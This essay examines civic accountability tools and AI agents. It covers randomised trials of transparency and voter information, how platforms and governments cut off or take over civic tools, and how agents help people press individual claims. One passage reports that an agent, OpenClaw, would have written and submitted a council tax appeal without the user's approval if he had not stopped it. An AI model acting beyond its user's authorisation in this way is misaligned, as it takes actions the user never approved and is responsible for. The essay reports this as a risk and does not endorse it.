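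Filing a request for information can sometimes help people get a public service. *Social Accountability* (Fox, 2015) describes an Indian experiment in which Peisakhin and Pinto compared ways for poor people to get a food ration card. Officials ignored most of those who simply applied. Applicants who also filed an official request, asking what had happened to their application and how long the district usually took, consistently got their cards, and only bribery was as effective. Indian law allows a small fine for officials who don't answer such requests, and the researchers suspected that officials also feared for their promotions, though the experiment couldn't confirm the motive.

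### Telling voters how politicians perform

Officials who ignore complaints may still have to worry about elections, because voters who learn of a politician's bad record could vote them out. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest coordinated test of this idea, known as Metaketa I. Seven research teams planned matching randomised trials in six countries. Before seeing any data, they fixed their joint analysis and promised to publish it whatever the results. The Indian trial fell through, leaving two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico.

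In the two months before an election, the teams gave randomly chosen voters accurate, nonpartisan facts about the incumbent by leaflet, text message or video. Brazilian voters learned whether an auditor had rejected their mayor's accounts. Voters in Benin learned how active their representative had been in the National Assembly compared with other members. Most teams first asked voters what they believed about the incumbent, so they could tell whether the facts would be good or bad news to each voter. Voters had a lot to learn, because their beliefs had almost no correlation with the record (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

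The pooled analysis covered 24,007 observations. The estimated effect of good news on support for the incumbent was an increase of 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −2.0 to 3.2), and that of bad news was an increase of 0.4 points (−2.8 to 3.5). Neither effect is distinguishable from zero, and turnout did not clearly change either. In a book chapter on the same trials, Dunning and his co-authors report that voters remembered some of what they had been told but did not think differently of the candidates. IGC's policy brief *Information and electoral accountability* (2019) gives several possible reasons. People may distrust the source or reject facts that clash with their beliefs, and politicians can respond with their own arguments.

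The null result in these trials makes it very unlikely that private leaflets of this kind reduce a badly performing incumbent's vote share by ten points on average. It doesn't exclude a loss of two points, which would decide a close race. The researchers calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about five points. The average doesn't appear to hide a success in one country and a failure in another, because the effect on vote choice wasn't significant in any of the six trials, and nearly all the estimates were close to zero.

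The null result is also limited to what the teams tried, which was informing voters individually, once, shortly before an election. Three of the teams gave other voters the same facts in public, where they could see that their neighbours knew too. Good news then had a large effect, though most of it came from a single study, and bad news had no effect. Dunning and colleagues leave open whether a much larger campaign would work.

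### Six meetings in a village

The Metaketa voters received facts and had to decide alone what to do with them. In another pair of trials, people also met, made plans and approached the authorities. The Transparency for Development project built on an experiment in Uganda in which villagers and health workers discussed report cards on their clinic, and child deaths fell by about a third. *Can transparency and accountability programs improve health?* (Arkedis, Creighton and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar programme in Indonesia and Tanzania. In each country, 100 villages received the programme and 100 did not.

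In each village, a facilitator brought together about fifteen residents for six meetings over three months. The residents heard how many local women had check-ups during pregnancy and gave birth in a clinic, discussed why the numbers weren't higher, and decided what to do. The project gave them no money, equipment or introductions to officials. A year and a half after the meetings ended, survey teams interviewed about 12,000 women who had recently given birth.

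On average, the programme had no detectable effect on the use or content of care, infant growth or women's sense of civic power. All the estimated effects were below 0.1 standard deviations, which is about five percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome that splits people roughly in half, as giving birth in a health facility did at the start. The intervals ruled out effects of 0.1 standard deviations for about half of the main outcomes and 0.2 for the rest.

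The team also interviewed participants and the people they had approached, so it could see at which stage efforts stopped. The figures below show the share of villages that reached each stage with actions other than educating neighbours. Those for trying, completing and succeeding come from interviews in a sample of 65 villages.

| Stage | Indonesia | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|
| Planned at least one action | 100% | 100% |
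| Tried one | 93% | 100% |
| Completed one | 59% | 83% |
| Achieved the aim of one | 44% | 46% |
| Recalled a tangible improvement 18 months later | 41% | 30% |
| Recalled two or more | 14% | 4% |

The residents were willing to act, but some of what they did, such as planting a garden at the clinic, was very unlikely to have made babies healthier. Others made a single request to an official and had no way to follow it up. Nearly all the groups also set out to teach their neighbours about safe childbirth, but in Indonesia about two-thirds of recent mothers knew of such a campaign whether or not their village had been in the programme.

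The project's own team later published a series of local success stories, including Results for Development's *Bright spots in a null RCT* (randomised controlled trial). A few villages could have gained a great deal even though the average effect was zero, but it is harder to show that the programme caused any one village's gains. Some villages in the programme got an ambulance or a new clinic building, but governments in both countries were improving maternal care anyway, and villages without the programme saw improvements too. Comparing the two groups of villages shows only the programme's average effect.

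### Fox's case for a bigger dose

Fox had offered an explanation for results like these before either set of trials appeared. He reviewed 25 quantitative evaluations and divided them into two approaches. In a tactical approach, an outside group gives local people information and relies on their voice alone to get the authorities to act. A strategic approach combines measures that make it safer for people to act together, link them with groups in other places, and coordinate their demands with reforms that make the state better able to respond, an ability Fox calls "teeth".

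He compares a tactical project to a vaccine given at too low a dose, whose failure is little evidence about whether a full dose would work. In one influential trial in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, a charity told parents how badly their children were learning and explained the village committees through which they could press for better schools. But the committees barely existed, as 92% or so of villagers had never heard of them and a quarter of the parents who officially sat on one denied being members. The information did not get the committees working, so the trial couldn't show what a working committee would have achieved.

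Fox's favourable cases involve more state power. In Indonesia, the promise of a central audit cut the share of village road money that went missing by eight percentage points, from 24%, and Fox stresses that officials mainly feared having the findings read out to their neighbours. Brazilian cities that let residents help set the budget spent more of it on sanitation and health and had lower infant mortality. The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh bypassed local politicians and sent officials to hold public hearings on its rural jobs programme, which ran better there than in states that held no such hearings or let politicians take them over.

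The account is persuasive but would be difficult to prove wrong. Researchers can't randomly assign willing governments, and the places that adopt strategic reforms are likely to differ from others in ways that also improve services. When several measures run together for years, researchers can't tell from a success which of them mattered. After a failure, a defender can always say that the reforms didn't go far enough. Fox warns that his cases vary in how fully strategic they are and do not prove a general rule. In a later essay, *How can a rethink of lessons from field experiments inform future research* (2019), he grants that such strategies are "certainly hard to measure".

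The Ugandan report cards are an awkward case for Fox. He counts them as a success and points to the written agreements between villagers and health workers. But Arkedis and colleagues cite a second Ugandan trial, closely modelled on the first and run fifteen years later, that found little effect on health or the use of clinics. If the first success depended on its time or place, no one could have predicted that from either label.

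*The Contingent Payoff of Transparency* (Atiku, Okoh and Olakotan, 2026) draws on 49 studies of health services and reaches a conclusion close to Fox's. Publishing information by itself rarely improved care or lowered prices. Forums where patients could question staff had mixed results, while purchasing rules with real penalties often had large effects. For example, when Colombia began to buy hepatitis C drugs centrally, their price fell by more than 90%.

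This supports Fox's argument less than it first seems to. The reviewers treat a forum without authority as having almost no "voice", so its failure fits their theory by definition. A state that buys for a whole country also gains bargaining power, which could explain the lower price even if transparency had no effect. Reviews and trials with quite different methods do support the narrower finding that information alone seldom changes what an institution does.

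### Who must act, at what cost, and what if they don't?

For someone designing or choosing a citizens' agent, this evidence raises three main questions: which official must act, what would that person have to give up to act, and what happens to them if they do nothing?

The villagers in Indonesia and Tanzania often failed at the first step because many of them did not know, or could not reach, anyone with power over staff or supplies. An AI agent should be good at identifying the right person. It can read an organisation chart, a budget and regulations, and work out that a clinic's medicine depends on an order that a particular district officer signs every quarter. MajiVoice's work orders served the same purpose from inside the institution.

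Responding to citizens involves paperwork, which an agent can reduce by sending a complete file with the right form and the meter number. But it also takes money and time, and can cause officials trouble with their colleagues. In the Pakistani province of Punjab, the government called and texted people who had used public services to ask about quality and bribes. It made more than six million contacts, and about 15% of the people answered. Senior managers wanted to act on the answers, but civil service rules made it hard to punish anyone. Peixoto and Fox count about 6,000 administrative actions, mostly warnings. Some officials had learned to enter false phone numbers for the people they served.

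An electricity company in the Dominican Republic ran a similar follow-up system and used customers' answers to set bonuses and start disciplinary cases. By its own account, reports of corruption fell by 70%. Its staff lost money if customers were unhappy, whereas an official in Punjab usually risked only a warning and a Ugandan MP who ignored a U-Report poll risked nothing.

An agent cannot create a penalty by writing a better letter, but it can look for an existing penalty. The ration-card applicants found one in a different law from the one that entitled them to food, where most people would not think to look. In Kenya, a customer's agent might do better to copy the water regulator into a complaint than to send the company a third reminder. If the agent finds no regulator, court, deadline or election that the official has reason to worry about, it should tell its user before she spends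 more time on the case.

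## How civic tools are cut off, absorbed or taken over

A tool can stop working even after it has found the right official and a penalty the official fears, because it depends on things other people control, such as a data feed, an account or a legal right of access. Apart from running out of money, civic tools have lost their usefulness or independence in four main ways. Some lose their data when a supplier cuts it off. Others lose their independence when the executive takes over the office that runs them. Some are captured, meaning they come to serve the institutions they were meant to check because those institutions fund them. Others stay open to the public while officials make the decisions elsewhere.

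### Loss of supply

In 2017, people could see a political ad on Facebook only if Facebook chose to show it to them. The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021) recounts how journalists at ProPublica got around this with a browser extension that copied ads from volunteers' feeds to a public database. In 2019, Facebook blocked ProPublica from collecting data on how advertisers had targeted the ads. Researchers at New York University later took over the project and launched their own extension, Ad Observer, which about 16,000 people installed.

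These volunteers saw a tiny share of the millions of political ads that ran each year. Facebook had by then opened an official ad library, which covered far more ads but did not show how they were targeted. The researchers combined the two sources on a public website, the Ad Observatory. They also used the data to check how well Facebook detected political ads that advertisers had not declared, and found that it caught about 90% of them but still left hundreds of thousands out of the library.

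In August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' personal accounts but did not disable the extension. Facebook had no accounts for research, so the team had used their own to reach the ad library. Without those accounts, the Ad Observatory went down, along with a private tool that civil society groups used to monitor hate and misinformation. Other researchers who got their data from the team lost it too.

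Facebook justified the suspension on privacy grounds. Clark (2021), in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, wrote that the extension broke the company's rules against scraping (automated copying) and collected data about people without their consent. The company had warned the researchers a year earlier and offered them other data on election ads, which they declined. Clark also cited Facebook's privacy obligations under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Samuel Levine, the FTC's acting head of consumer protection, replied in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research, and that the company had since admitted the order did not require the suspension.

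Laura Edelson, who led the project, told The Markup that the supposedly private data were the names and pages of advertisers, which anyone could see. Facebook also let the extension keep running, which is odd if the extension was the danger. Facebook's real motive is less certain. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation, points out that the suspension came hours after Edelson told Facebook that her team was studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. But Facebook had sent its formal demand ten months earlier. A year after the suspension, the team launched a new version of the site in time for the midterm elections. A news report quoted by Election Law Blog said the team did this despite the ban. Edelson said she was afraid of being sued.

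The researchers had also lost access to CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, then called Facebook, had bought it in 2016, and closed it for everyone in August 2024, less than three months before an American presidential election. Researchers and nonprofit groups protested (Ortutay, 2024). Meta said on the CrowdTangle help page that it wanted to focus on a replacement, the Meta Content Library, designed to meet new legal requirements on sharing data. It also said the new tools were more comprehensive, which is plausible, since CrowdTangle had covered only larger pages and groups. But Meta accepted applications only from academic and nonprofit research bodies. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle* (2024) called the replacement virtually useless to journalists.

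For years, Twitter, now X, let researchers collect millions of tweets a day for free through its API, an interface that lets programs request data directly. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and by the following spring it was charging $100 a month for only 10,000 tweets and between $42,000 and $210,000 a month for larger plans. Musk said that scammers were abusing the free service to run bots. Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don’t forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023) attributed the change to a search for revenue, and reprinted a letter from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research warning that it would jeopardise more than 250 projects.

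The Coalition later surveyed 167 affected researchers and found that they had cancelled, halted or moved more than 100 projects, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023). One casualty was Botometer, a bot-detection tool that Musk himself had cited. The respondents were probably those who had suffered most, so the survey doesn't show what share of all Twitter research stopped. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) identified ads by a label that the API attached to each tweet, but Twitter withdrew both the label and the researchers' free access while they were still collecting data.

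Politwoops, an archive of tweets that politicians had deleted, depended on Twitter's permission to operate. The Sunlight Foundation, an American transparency group, launched the US version in 2012. Within days Twitter objected that it broke the API's rules, then relented, according to the project lead's account in The Daily Dot. In 2015, Twitter cut off the feed. Sunlight said, in a statement quoted by PublicSource, that the company had told it there was no appeal. Twitter restored access that December. ProPublica took over the project in 2016, and the archive grew to more than half a million tweets before Twitter, under Musk, disabled the function that detected deletions. The code was open source throughout, but any copy of the program would have needed the same feed.

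### Takeover by the executive

The United States Digital Service began in 2014, after the government's health insurance website failed at launch. Its engineers worked from the White House budget office and went into agencies to repair systems the public relied on. Gordon and Kleiman (2025), in *DOGE Is Using AI To Centralize Government Power*, credit it with helping to distribute Covid tests and making veterans' benefits easier to get. The engineers needed access to agency systems to repair them, and agencies had good reason to grant it to people who came to help and had White House backing.

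On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order that renamed the unit the United States DOGE Service, after the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting project associated with Musk. The order required the service's head to report to the White House chief of staff, and required agencies to give the service full and prompt access to all their unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed.

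The first order's stated purpose was to modernise federal technology and make the government more efficient and productive. A second order, in March, presented data sharing between agencies as a way to find fraud, overpayments and duplicated work. These are ordinary aims, and agencies miss some fraud when they cannot compare records. In an opinion article, Gordon and Kleiman describe the old service as a "convenient shell" for a seizure of control. They cite reports that DOGE scanned federal employees' messages for hostility to Musk or Trump and wanted to merge personal records from many agencies into one database.

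Engineers had originally needed privileged access to an agency's systems to fix them. The access outlasted that purpose because it was tied to the office rather than to specific repairs. The order turned it into a general right of access and gave the office a much broader mission. By renaming an existing unit, the president also got staff and a place in the White House without asking Congress to create a new body. A temporary organisation inside the service was due to end on 4 July 2026, but the order's other provisions were to remain in force.

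In February 2025, 21 of the service's staff resigned together, saying they would not help to compromise government systems or put people's data at risk. The office lost experienced engineers as a result but kept its access. Unions sued over Social Security records, and a judge restricted DOGE's access to them. The Supreme Court lifted the restriction in June while the case continued.

A similar group, 18F, worked inside the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's property and purchasing, and helped other agencies build and buy software. On 1 March 2025, the GSA told 18F's staff that it was eliminating the unit, which it had classed as "non-critical", as part of wider workforce cuts. 18F had published much of its code and its guides, so outsiders could keep using them, but they could not reproduce its position inside government, where other agencies could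 hire it to examine their systems.

### Absorption by paying customers

A civic tool can be taken over by purchase if its makers have to sell it. Keeping a legislative database up to date takes constant work because every legislature publishes its bills differently and sometimes redesigns its website. The organisations most willing to pay for this work are those with a financial stake in a bill.

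Open States, another Sunlight project, began in 2009. It collected bills and votes from the fifty American state legislatures in a free database, so that residents could see what their representatives were doing without learning how to use the statehouse website. After Sunlight shut its technology team in 2016, the project continued independently. In 2021 it joined Civic Eagle, a company later renamed Plural, which sells bill-tracking software to organisations that want to influence legislation. The company kept the data free, so the public lost much less than Twitter's researchers had. But the project lost some of its independence, because its upkeep now depended on a business whose paying customers included the kind of people it had helped the public to watch.

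Commercial and free trackers use much the same public records. FiscalNote, founded in 2013, sells to companies, lobbying groups and public bodies. It can alert a client to a bill that affects its industry, estimate the bill's chances, and record the client's dealings with each legislator. GovTrack, which Joshua Tauberer started as a student in 2004, lets anyone look up a bill in Congress, see who sponsored it and how members voted, and receive free alerts. A tenant can use GovTrack to learn that a housing bill exists, but a property company's lobbyist also has software to help decide whom to call about it. Galanter's repeat players can spread the cost of such a subscription over many bills, whereas the tenant may care about only one.

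CrowdTangle also moved away from its first users. Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool* reports that it was meant for community organising but soon became a service that helped publishers understand what was spreading online. Facebook then bought it. For several years the tool still worked well for outsiders, and Facebook's own staff trained researchers to use it. But the purchase also let Meta close the tool later without asking anyone else.

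A tool's makers may want government to absorb it. Most major American cities now run a 311 service, which residents can call or open on their phones to report a pothole or a broken streetlight. Unlike a volunteer group, a city can advertise such a service to everyone and connect it directly to its repair crews. Peixoto and Fox also found that government involvement and responsiveness tended to go together. GovTrack also benefited when government took on part of its work. It began by extracting information from congressional web pages, and Congress later published much of that information as bulk data that any program could read.

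This reply is convincing for tools that deliver a service, but weaker for tools that expose how an institution behaves. A resident who wants a streetlight repaired loses little if the city owns the app, but to find out whether the city repairs lights faster in rich districts, she needs data that the city may prefer not to publish. Kleiman, Gordon and Garcia (2025), in *Making AI Work for the Public*, count themselves among the civic technologists who fell into an "efficiency trap", making existing programmes faster and cheaper when they should have asked what residents needed. An absorbed tool can be popular and useful even if residents can no longer use it to raise questions its owner dislikes.

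### Display without effect

We the People, a petition website opened by the White House in 2011, promised an official reply to any petition that gathered enough signatures, eventually 100,000 in thirty days. Officials could keep this promise by restating existing policy. Open-data portals can disappoint in the same way if they publish thousands of files but leave out the fields needed to trace a payment.

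A government petition site can work when officials are willing to act. In 2013, about 114,000 people signed a petition asking for the right to unlock their mobile phones for use on other networks. The White House agreed, and Congress passed a law allowing it in 2014. It is therefore hard to tell in advance whether a consultation is empty. A better test is to check afterwards whether any decision changed and who had the power to change it.

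Companies can also offer access that is of little use in practice. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to let qualifying researchers study their public data, but the platforms handle the applications themselves. Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Post-API Age*, collected 180 survey responses from researchers and interviewed 19. Most of those who had applied had been rejected or had heard nothing. Some who gained access found the tools clunky or missing the data they needed. The most common reason people gave for not applying to X or the Meta Content Library was a problematic application process.

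The survey relied on volunteers and recruited partly through groups that campaign for access, so it may overstate the frustration. It also ran while the programmes were new. But in October 2025, the European Commission similarly made a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports that the companies' burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data.

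In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Bellissens (2026) reports in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* that some of the information in X's public ad archive was wrong, and Pingen (2025) reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that X's terms barred researchers from collecting public data themselves. X and Musk asked an EU court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the American government applied to join the case on their side, and the US Department of Justice accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach" in *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). A legal right to data can therefore depend on a dispute between governments in which researchers have no say.

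Regulators have had more success with another part of the same law. When the Commission charged Meta in 2025, it counted 11 to 20 clicks to report an illegal post on Facebook or Instagram. The law allows fines of up to 6% of a company's global annual revenue. On 30 November 2026, the Commission accepted Meta's binding commitment to cut the process to two clicks within four months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*). The findings on researchers' access were still unresolved.

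### Who can switch an agent off?

AI agents have these weaknesses too, and the company that supplies the model can also withdraw it, change it or raise its price. An open-weight model gives the designer a fallback, but it would not have helped Politwoops, which lost access to its data. The Ad Observatory's extension survived because volunteers supplied data from their own browsers, and an agent could collect evidence from consenting users in the same way. This evidence covers less than an official feed, so it is best to start collecting it before the feed disappears.

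An agent with good data may still rely on an account that a platform can close, and some platforms block agents altogether. If the agent works inside government, the history of the Digital Service is a reason to grant access for a particular task and let it expire, so that whoever takes control of the agent next does not inherit that access. A paying customer or a public partner can also stop part of an agent's work without touching its software, by making certain questions too risky to ask. A company can quickly rewrite the terms of service that allow access, whereas a right set out in legislation usually takes longer to remove, though a regulator may take years to enforce it.

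Suppose a residents' group builds an agent to check how quickly its city repairs the roads. The agent reads the city's data feed, logs in through an account the city issued, and operates under terms the city can change. The group should ask who can withdraw the agent's model, data, access or legal permission. In this case, the city can withdraw all of them except the model.

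## Agents that press one person's claim

Most people who turn to a citizens' agent will want to change one decision, such as a tax bill, a withheld deposit or an insurer's refusal to pay for a drug, rather than reform the institution that made it. An agent can already do most of the paperwork in such a case for very little money, but how often the person then wins is much less certain.

### One appeal from start to finish

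Council tax is an annual British charge on homes, and the bill depends on which value band a home falls into. Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, recounts in Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* how he asked an agent called OpenClaw whether his band was fair. It quickly found that his band was higher than all his neighbours' and suggested what to do next. Loosemore stopped it there because he realised it would otherwise have written and submitted an appeal by itself. He estimated that the whole job would have taken one click and cost about 12p. He never let the agent finish, but current agents can do all the remaining steps.

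The agent would have begun by gathering records. According to Loosemore, it would have taken floor areas from the public register of energy certificates, measured extensions on Ordnance Survey maps, and collected old sale prices and bedroom counts. This case is unusually easy because nearly all the evidence is public. A patient who appeals against an insurer has to supply her medical records and the denial letter, or give the agent access to the accounts that hold them. She also has to tell the agent facts that no record contains, for example that the cheaper drug made her too ill to work.

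Next, the agent has to find the rule. In England, a home's council tax band depends on what it would have sold for in April 1991, so a higher band than next door's doesn't prove a mistake. An agent can find this on a government website in seconds. But it can also misread a rule or cite one that doesn't exist, and a user without legal training may not notice.

Comparing similar cases could take an amateur several evenings. An agent can compare twenty houses by size, age and sale price and pick out the closest matches. But it can't see that the house next door has a damp cellar, so the user still needs to check the list and remove bad comparisons.

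Many people already use AI for drafting. After losing an eviction case in Long Beach, California, Lynn White gave AI tools her court papers and asked them to look for errors in the rulings and draft arguments for an appeal, according to HSJ Chronicle's *Self-Represented Litigants Turn to AI as Legal Shortcut*.

Agents can also submit the finished form, but there are good reasons to make them ask the user first. The user is responsible for what the form says, and an appeal could lead the Valuation Office Agency, which sets the bands, to raise the user's band instead of lowering it. Garfield AI, a British law firm that uses AI to pursue small debts, asks the client to approve every step, according to the blog Live in the Future.

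After filing, software is better suited than a busy person to tracking the deadlines. But many institutions still answer by post, so the user has to photograph the letter for the agent. If the institution rejects the claim, the agent can prepare an appeal to the next body up, in this case an independent valuation tribunal. People still present the case at most hearings, and a human barrister argued for Garfield's side when it won a contested trial. The user also has to decide when to give up, and has little reason to do so when another round costs almost nothing.

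The public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan use the term "administrative burden" for the effort of dealing with the state. They divide it into learning costs (finding out what help exists and how to claim it), compliance costs (filling in forms, collecting evidence, attending interviews) and psychological costs (such as stress and the shame of asking). Agents are best at reducing learning and compliance costs. They may ease psychological costs by calmly explaining a threatening letter, but they can't shorten the wait for a decision, which is stressful when next month's rent depends on it.

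Loosemore argues that many public services rely on this burden to put off people who qualify, which he calls both unfair and politically convenient. If he is right, agents will remove a hidden form of rationing, and public offices will face more claims once thousands of people use agents.

### When a claim is worth filing

A simple calculation shows how an agent changes one person's decision. If *p* is her chance of success, *V* is the value of the claim and *C* is what it costs her to file, then filing is worthwhile when

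*p* × *V* > *C*

Suppose a woman has a $300 claim with a 30% chance of success, so it is worth $90 on average. Filing it takes five hours, which costs her $100 if she values her time at $20 an hour, so she doesn't file. With an agent, she spends about twenty minutes checking the draft and pays about a dollar for computing. Her total cost is then roughly $8, so she files. But the institution can use an agent too. If its agent finds enough gaps and counter-arguments to cut her chance to 5%, her claim is worth only $15 on average. She still files, but her expected gain after costs is only about $7.

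| Who has an agent | Chance of success | Average value of claim | Cost of filing | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | $90 | $100 | −$10 |
| The claimant | 30% | $90 | $8 | $82 |
| Both sides | 5% | $15 | $8 | $7 |

Suppose a hundred people have the same claim. Without agents, none of them files and the institution pays nothing. When only the claimants have agents, all of them file, about thirty win, and the institution pays $9,000. When the institution has an agent too, all hundred still file, but only about five win and it pays $1,500. Its agent saves it $7,500, so it would make sense for the institution to spend up to that much on one. Counting only filings would miss this difference, because all hundred people file in both cases.

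By the same calculation, cheaper filing should also bring in weaker claims. If filing costs $100, a $300 claim is worth filing only if its chance of success is above one in three, but at $8 a chance above about 3% is enough. The average success rate can therefore fall even if agents improve every claim, which makes the evidence on outcomes hard to interpret.

### What happens to AI-assisted claims

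Agents could help many Americans challenge their health insurers, because few people appeal when they are refused coverage. The software company IntuitionLabs reports that Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the public insurance scheme for older Americans, refused to approve 4.1 million treatments, tests and prescriptions in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed against only 11.5% of the refusals, but 80.7% of these appeals, or about 380,000, succeeded at least in part. If agents doubled the number of appeals, and the extra ones succeeded half as often, patients would win roughly 190,000 more.

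Companies that sell AI-written appeals report similar success rates. Claimable charges about $50 per appeal, and its co-founder Warris Bokhari told Time (2026) that 80% of them succeed. This is the company's own figure, for conditions it chose, and Medicare Advantage patients did about as well in general. Success rates for ordinary appeals also vary too much for one percentage to mean much. UCSF's *Insurance Appeals* reports that independent reviewers in four states overturned nearly a third of denials of genetic tests for cancer patients. But *Reasons for and Outcomes of Medicare Part D Appeals* found that second-level appeals over GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, rarely succeeded. To show that AI helps, a study would have to compare similar denials appealed with and without it.

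Individual stories are also hard to interpret. iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025) describes a patient called Reisen who lost two appeals over a brand-name drug. She won the third with an eleven-page letter from Counterforce Health, a free AI service. But she sent this letter to Pennsylvania's insurance regulator, so a different reviewer, as well as the new letter, may have contributed to the result. In *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* (2026), Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues had ChatGPT-5 write letters requesting approval for kidney patients' drugs in 29 scenarios. They rated the letters for correctness and clinical reasoning, but these ratings don't show whether an insurer would have approved the requests.

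Doctors' billing staff challenge denials, as patients do. According to *Variation in medical claim denials*, commercial insurers eventually reversed 46% of their refusals to pay for professional services. Billing staff probably obtained most of these reversals, since Bokhari says fewer than 1% of people appeal. They are repeat players in Galanter's sense, and they fight only for bills the practice wants paid.

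PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* reports that insurers are responding with AI of their own. WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials* quotes the law professor Jennifer Oliva, who expects an "AI arms race". Bokhari replied that insurers had used AI against patients first. There is little evidence yet on whether insurers' AI has reduced patients' chances, as in the last row of the table.

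The evidence on welfare benefits is thinner. Loosemore reports that benefit appeals to Britain's Department for Work and Pensions have risen by more than 60% since the first AI tools for them appeared in 2022. This figure doesn't show how many claimants used AI or how many won, and disability claims were rising after the pandemic anyway.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts. The share in which people represented themselves had long been steady at about 11% but reached 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. An AI-text detector they ran on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

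Results have changed much less than the number of filings. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports Shah and Levy's finding that judges dismissed about 60% of self-represented cases before AI and 63% afterwards, while settlements rose from about 20% to 23%. Fewer than 1% of people without lawyers win.

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) checked the wording of more than 12,000 complaints for signs of AI, mostly even sentence lengths, words that chatbots favour and a varied vocabulary. Among recent complaints that did not use a court template, the flagged ones looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words against 4.4 for the rest. But judges dismissed 61% of the flagged cases that had ended and 54% of the others. Few cases reached a judgment, and plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged ones and 8.4% of the others, a gap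 that could easily be chance.

These figures don't show that AI ruins good cases, because people with weaker cases may have relied on it more, as the filing calculation would suggest, and the detector would have missed those who edited their drafts well. A steady success rate on more cases also means more successes. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to a hint in Shah and Levy's data that AI may be helping people get to court and perhaps win, though Shah and Levy do not draw this conclusion.

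Cohen-Sasson counts an average of 4,152 filings a quarter by plaintiffs without lawyers before ChatGPT and 6,423 after it. If the settlement rates that MLex gives apply to these filings, settlements rose from roughly 830 a quarter to 1,480. Some settlements are worth very little, but the extra filings should not all be counted as wasted.

Help with paperwork can also do harm. In an Arizona study, tenants facing eviction received a link to a website where they could look up their case, investigate defences and have an answer to the court filled in automatically. The help left tenants worse off, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025). The website was ordinary software, but it offered much of what an agent would.

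Some tenants never respond to the court, so a tool that writes appeals will not help them. Stanford University (2026) describes a pilot of an AI tool that helps court staff spot legal errors before the court enters a judgment against someone who did not respond. The tenant would not need to have an agent or know that she had a defence.

### The robot lawyer

People choosing an agent have to rely largely on what its seller tells them. DoNotPay sold online subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer" and claimed that customers could use it to "sue anyone at the press of a button".

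The FTC charged DoNotPay with deceptive marketing in September 2024. Ferguson (2024) summarises the complaint in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. DoNotPay's website credited a glowing quotation to the *Los Angeles Times*, but a high-school student had written it for a young people's blog that the newspaper hosted. More seriously, the FTC alleged that nobody at the company had tested the quality of its legal documents and advice. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* adds that DoNotPay falsely claimed it could check a small business's website for breaches of the law using only the owner's email address.

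DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. It agreed to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop comparing its service to a human lawyer unless it had evidence for the comparison. One campaign group also wanted compulsory audits, but the FTC (2025) decided the evidence requirement was enough. The order limits what DoNotPay can advertise but does not require it to publish how often its customers win.

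Ferguson did not want the case to discourage better products. He doubted that defending lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a company built a system that gave accurate legal advice, or was honest about the limits of a less capable system. An honest seller could start by reporting how many users filed, how many won, and how similar people fared without the product.

### When one side has the better agent

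*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) defines its title term as the differences in power and results that arise when people have unequal access to agents. It examines whether people have an agent they can afford and know how to use, how good the agent is, and how many they can run. In the deposit dispute, the tenant may have one free agent that works from her emails, while the property company runs hundreds with access to every past case.

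An agent's quality includes its speed, its reliability and the databases it can reach, as well as the intelligence of its underlying model. Having more agents can partly make up for lower quality, since several weaker agents sometimes outperform a stronger one, but each extra agent adds less if they are all alike. Sharp and colleagues think agents differ from earlier technology because people can hand over whole tasks to them and because agents compete directly with each other. They also expect people with few other sources of help to depend more on agents, and therefore to suffer more when an agent fails.

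Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested what happens when unequal agents bargain. They had nine language models haggle over real cars, electronics and houses in simulated sales of up to thirty rounds. They gave the buyer's agent a budget and told it to get the lowest price, and they gave the seller's agent the estimated wholesale cost and told it to make a profit. Compared with sales in which DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, acted for both sides, buyers with a weaker agent paid 1% to 2% more and sellers with a weaker agent took in 7% to 14% less.

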